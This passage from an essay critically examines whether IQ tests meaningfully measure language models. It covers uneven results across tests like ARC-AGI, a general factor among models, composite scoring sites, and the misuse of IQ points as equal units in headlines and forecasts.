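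In *ChatGPT's IQ*, Warne (2025) goes further than Chapman and argues that ChatGPT has no IQ. Warne is an intelligence researcher and chief scientist at RIOT IQ, and the article ends by recommending the company's IQ test, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. That is no reason to dismiss his argument, but part of it depends on how he defines intelligence. He holds that intelligence requires consciousness and that models lack it, so by his definition no test result could count as evidence that a model is intelligent.

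He also makes a testable claim that a model's performance declines rapidly on problems that go beyond its training data. GPT-5.6's score of 136 on Lott's offline test is hard to reconcile with that claim, at least for puzzles of this type. His observation that ChatGPT does well on some items but fails simple ones holds up better.

### How uneven the models are

The Finnish psychologist Eka Roivainen saw this unevenness in March 2023. He gave ChatGPT five of the six verbal parts of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a standard IQ test, and estimated its verbal IQ at 155. In people, the verbal score closely tracks the full score, so he reasoned in Scientific American that ChatGPT "appears to be very intelligent by any human standards". But when he asked it for the first name of the father of Sebastian's children, it replied that it couldn't tell which Sebastian he meant, even though the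 question contained the answer.

Roivainen concluded that IQ tests alone miss some aspects of intelligence. One riddle is weak evidence, but a larger study found a similar pattern. *Artificial intelligence models show massive gaps on traditional human intelligence tests* (Petrova, 2026) describes how Sherif Abdelkarim of the University of California, Irvine, and his colleagues gave 18 models an IQ test from 1996 with 14 types of question. GPT-4 got 79 percent of the verbal questions right and 53 percent of the numerical ones. Those percentages can't be compared directly, because the numerical questions may be harder for people too. The estimated IQs are more useful, and the best models scored about 125 on questions in text and about 103 on visual ones.

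A gap of 22 points would be plausible in one person. If the SAT correlation is a fair guide, people who score 125 on one kind of test average 118 on the other, and about one in thirteen of them scores 103 or less. But 103 was typical of the best models as a group, well below the 118 that a comparable group of people would average.

Every model scored zero at counting shapes hidden in a larger pattern, and none solved more than 20 percent of the missing-number puzzles. Weak visual perception may explain the first result, but it can't explain the second. The missing-number puzzles resemble matrix problems in that the solver has to find a rule and fill a gap.

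The study also tested three modes of Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on the same model with different hidden instructions. The creative mode scored up to 132, and the other two scored lower. A person's IQ score can also vary from day to day, but one line of instructions doesn't usually change it.

These results appeared in 2026, but GPT-4 and Bing Chat date from 2023. Newer models have been just as uneven, though in different skills. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on Lott's public test. That same month, it got no more than 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles on which people average 60 percent, according to *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*. Both tests require finding the rule behind a pattern, so a person with an IQ of 136 would surely have done better on ARC-AGI-2.

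The same thing happened a year later with ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well models explore unfamiliar environments. *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* (Harvey, 2026) reported in March that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.6 all scored under 1 percent, against 100 percent for people. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 141 on Lott's test that spring, according to VentureBeat (2026). In July, the newsletter essay *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called GPT-5.6's result on ARC-AGI-3 "at once so high and so low", depending on whether it was compared with other models or with people.

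These gaps close quickly. By November 2026 the best models had nearly solved ARC-AGI-2, and GPT-6 Astra scored well over 50% on ARC-AGI-3. The ARC tests also exaggerate the unevenness, because their designers look for tasks that people can do and models can't. Still, such tasks have been fairly easy to find. Techkoll's *Ingen av 18 AI-modeller svarade rätt varje gång i nytt Deepmind-test* (2026) reported that in November none of 18 models answered all the simple questions in Humanity's First Exam without a mistake.

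Chapman proposes a test designed for both people and AI, with norms from both. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whose work he cites, was still discussing how to build better measures in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026). Lott's site lists plans for a related test, an AI IQ test made up of "questions that often trip up AIs". That would expose weaknesses that matrix problems miss, but using only such questions would make every model look worse than it is. The test would also need results from people before anyone could call its scores IQs.

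### A general factor among models

Models do seem to have a general factor of their own. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests and found that models that did well on one test tended to do well on the rest. They left open whether the factor reflects something like intelligence or only accumulated learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation, relies on the same pattern when it combines many tests into one capability index, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 146 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 155. The scale is anchored to other models, with GPT-5 at 150, rather than to human norms, so these scores are not IQs, although they look like them.

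A general factor can exist alongside uneven skills, though the two seem contradictory at first. A made-up example, with scores on the human IQ scale, shows how.

| Model | Matrix problems | Counting hidden shapes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 60 |
| B | 125 | 75 |
| C | 140 | 90 |

The two skills are perfectly correlated across the three models, so either test would rank them the same way. But every model scores 50 points lower on counting shapes than on matrix problems. Model C scores 140 on matrix problems and 90 on counting shapes, while people who score 140 on matrix problems would, at the SAT correlation, average about 129 on counting shapes. The general factor makes comparisons between models more trustworthy, but not comparisons between models and people.

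The factor may also arise because language models differ greatly in size and age, and newer, larger ones tend to be better at most things. Similarly, if a researcher tested children aged 5 to 15 together, their spelling scores would correlate with their long-jump distances, because older children are better at both. Ilić and Gignac found that larger models scored higher on the general factor.

For some purposes the explanation doesn't matter. In a LessWrong discussion, one commenter was happy to call the scores "fake machine IQ", but had noticed that each new OpenAI model scored higher and was better at practical tasks. Another replied that models might keep improving until they reach the top scores on benchmarks without gaining the abilities people care about, such as acting on their own. The first commenter's argument rests on one user's impressions, and any two things that improve over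 time will appear to be related. But it fits Ilić and Gignac's findings as an argument for using the score to rank models.

Lott's stated aims were fairly modest. In *AIs ranked by IQ* he wrote that he found the ranking fascinating to make and that it helped him decide which models to try. Choosing a model requires only a ranking, so the construct validity objection barely applies to this use. The ranking was probably a good guide in early 2024, when scores ranged from the level of random guessing to just above 100. It is less useful now that the leading models get full marks.

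He also said that it helped him think about existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. This use is harder to justify, because the risk depends on abilities such as long-term planning, hacking and persuasion, and on what a model tends to do with them. A rising matrix score is some evidence that models in general are becoming more capable, but it can't show whether a particular model has reached a dangerous level in any of these. Lott concedes that the meaning of o1's score is open when he adds the condition "if IQ tests say anything", but that condition gives no reason to think that 120 means the same for o1 as for a person.

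### Combining several tests

Ryan Shea, an engineer and investor, tries to avoid the narrowness of matrix problems with his site AI IQ. According to VentureBeat, it groups 12 benchmarks into abstract, mathematical, programming and academic reasoning. Shea converts each result into an IQ using "hand-calibrated difficulty curves", then averages the four groups. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest score, at about 136.

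A model that is good at matrix problems but poor at maths would lose points on Shea's scale but not on Lott's. The average can still hide a weakness, because a model with 130 in all four groups gets the same score as one with 160, 150, 120 and 90. Critics on social media objected to this. One called AI "far too jagged" for a single number, and another noted that GPT-5.5 had topped out on a well-known knowledge test but still failed ClockBench, a test of reading clocks, half the time.

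Another critic complained of a lack of transparency. Shea names his benchmarks and shows the shape of each curve, but he hasn't published the data or the exact formulas. Those details matter because he uses the curves in place of human norms. Lott's public score is based on how people did on the same problems, while Shea's depends on his judgement of what IQ each benchmark result should correspond to. The two sites gave Gemini 3.1 Pro scores of 141 and about 131. The sites test different things, so neither score is the model's true IQ.

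### "Smarter than 98 percent of people"

When o3 scored 136, CryptoSlate ran a headline saying it surpassed 98 percent of the human population. That slightly understates the score, since 136 is above about 99 percent of people on the bell curve. On the offline test, o3 scored 116, which would put it above only about 86 percent of people, if that test's scale is right.

The public score supports the claim that o3, working from written descriptions, solved more of these 35 problems than about 99 percent of people would solve from pictures in 25 minutes. Calling o3 "smarter" than those people also assumes that the general factor applies to it as it does to humans, who tend to do well on other mental tests if they do well on one. That inference is reasonable, if uncertain, for a person, but it overestimated o3 in at least one area that anyone could check, since the average person easily beat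 it on ARC-AGI-2. It may also have underestimated o3 in other areas, because few people in the top 2 percent know as much law, chemistry and programming as o3 did.

### IQ points as a unit

News reports and forecasts also treat IQ points as equal steps, though the points are closer to rankings. Test-makers rank people by their results and then spread the ranks along a bell curve. Moving from 100 to 115 means passing 34 people in every hundred, while moving from 130 to 145 means passing two. Both gaps are 15 points by convention, and nothing in the method shows that they are the same increase in ability.

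Ratios mean even less. A model that goes from 13 right answers to 26 doubles its count, but its score rises by less than half, from 85 to 124. Neither increase measures how much more intelligent it has become. Brock (2026) goes further in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, arguing that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in amounts at all. Even if it does, the gaps between scores on Lott's charts are hard to interpret, and so is the slope of a line drawn through the scores. A higher score is still some evidence of a better model.

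Jaš drew such lines through Tracking AI's monthly best scores. The line for the public test fit poorly even for months that had already passed. It reached 120 in June 2025, although o1 had scored about that in September 2024 and o3 had scored 136 by April 2025. The line for the offline test was much more accurate. It reached 140 in June 2026, and the best score reported in July was 136, which may have been that test's ceiling.

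So a straight line can forecast scores tolerably well even if the points are not equal units of ability, but interpreting the forecast is harder. Jaš says at the outset that IQ-style testing is not a claim of "human-equivalent cognition", yet the paper also predicts that models will surpass over 99.87 percent of humanity in cognitive ability before the end of 2026. That percentage is the share of the bell curve below 145, the offline score projected for September 2026. Even a perfect forecast would have shown only that a model could solve enough of Lott's unpublished puzzles to score 145 on a scale with no known human norms.
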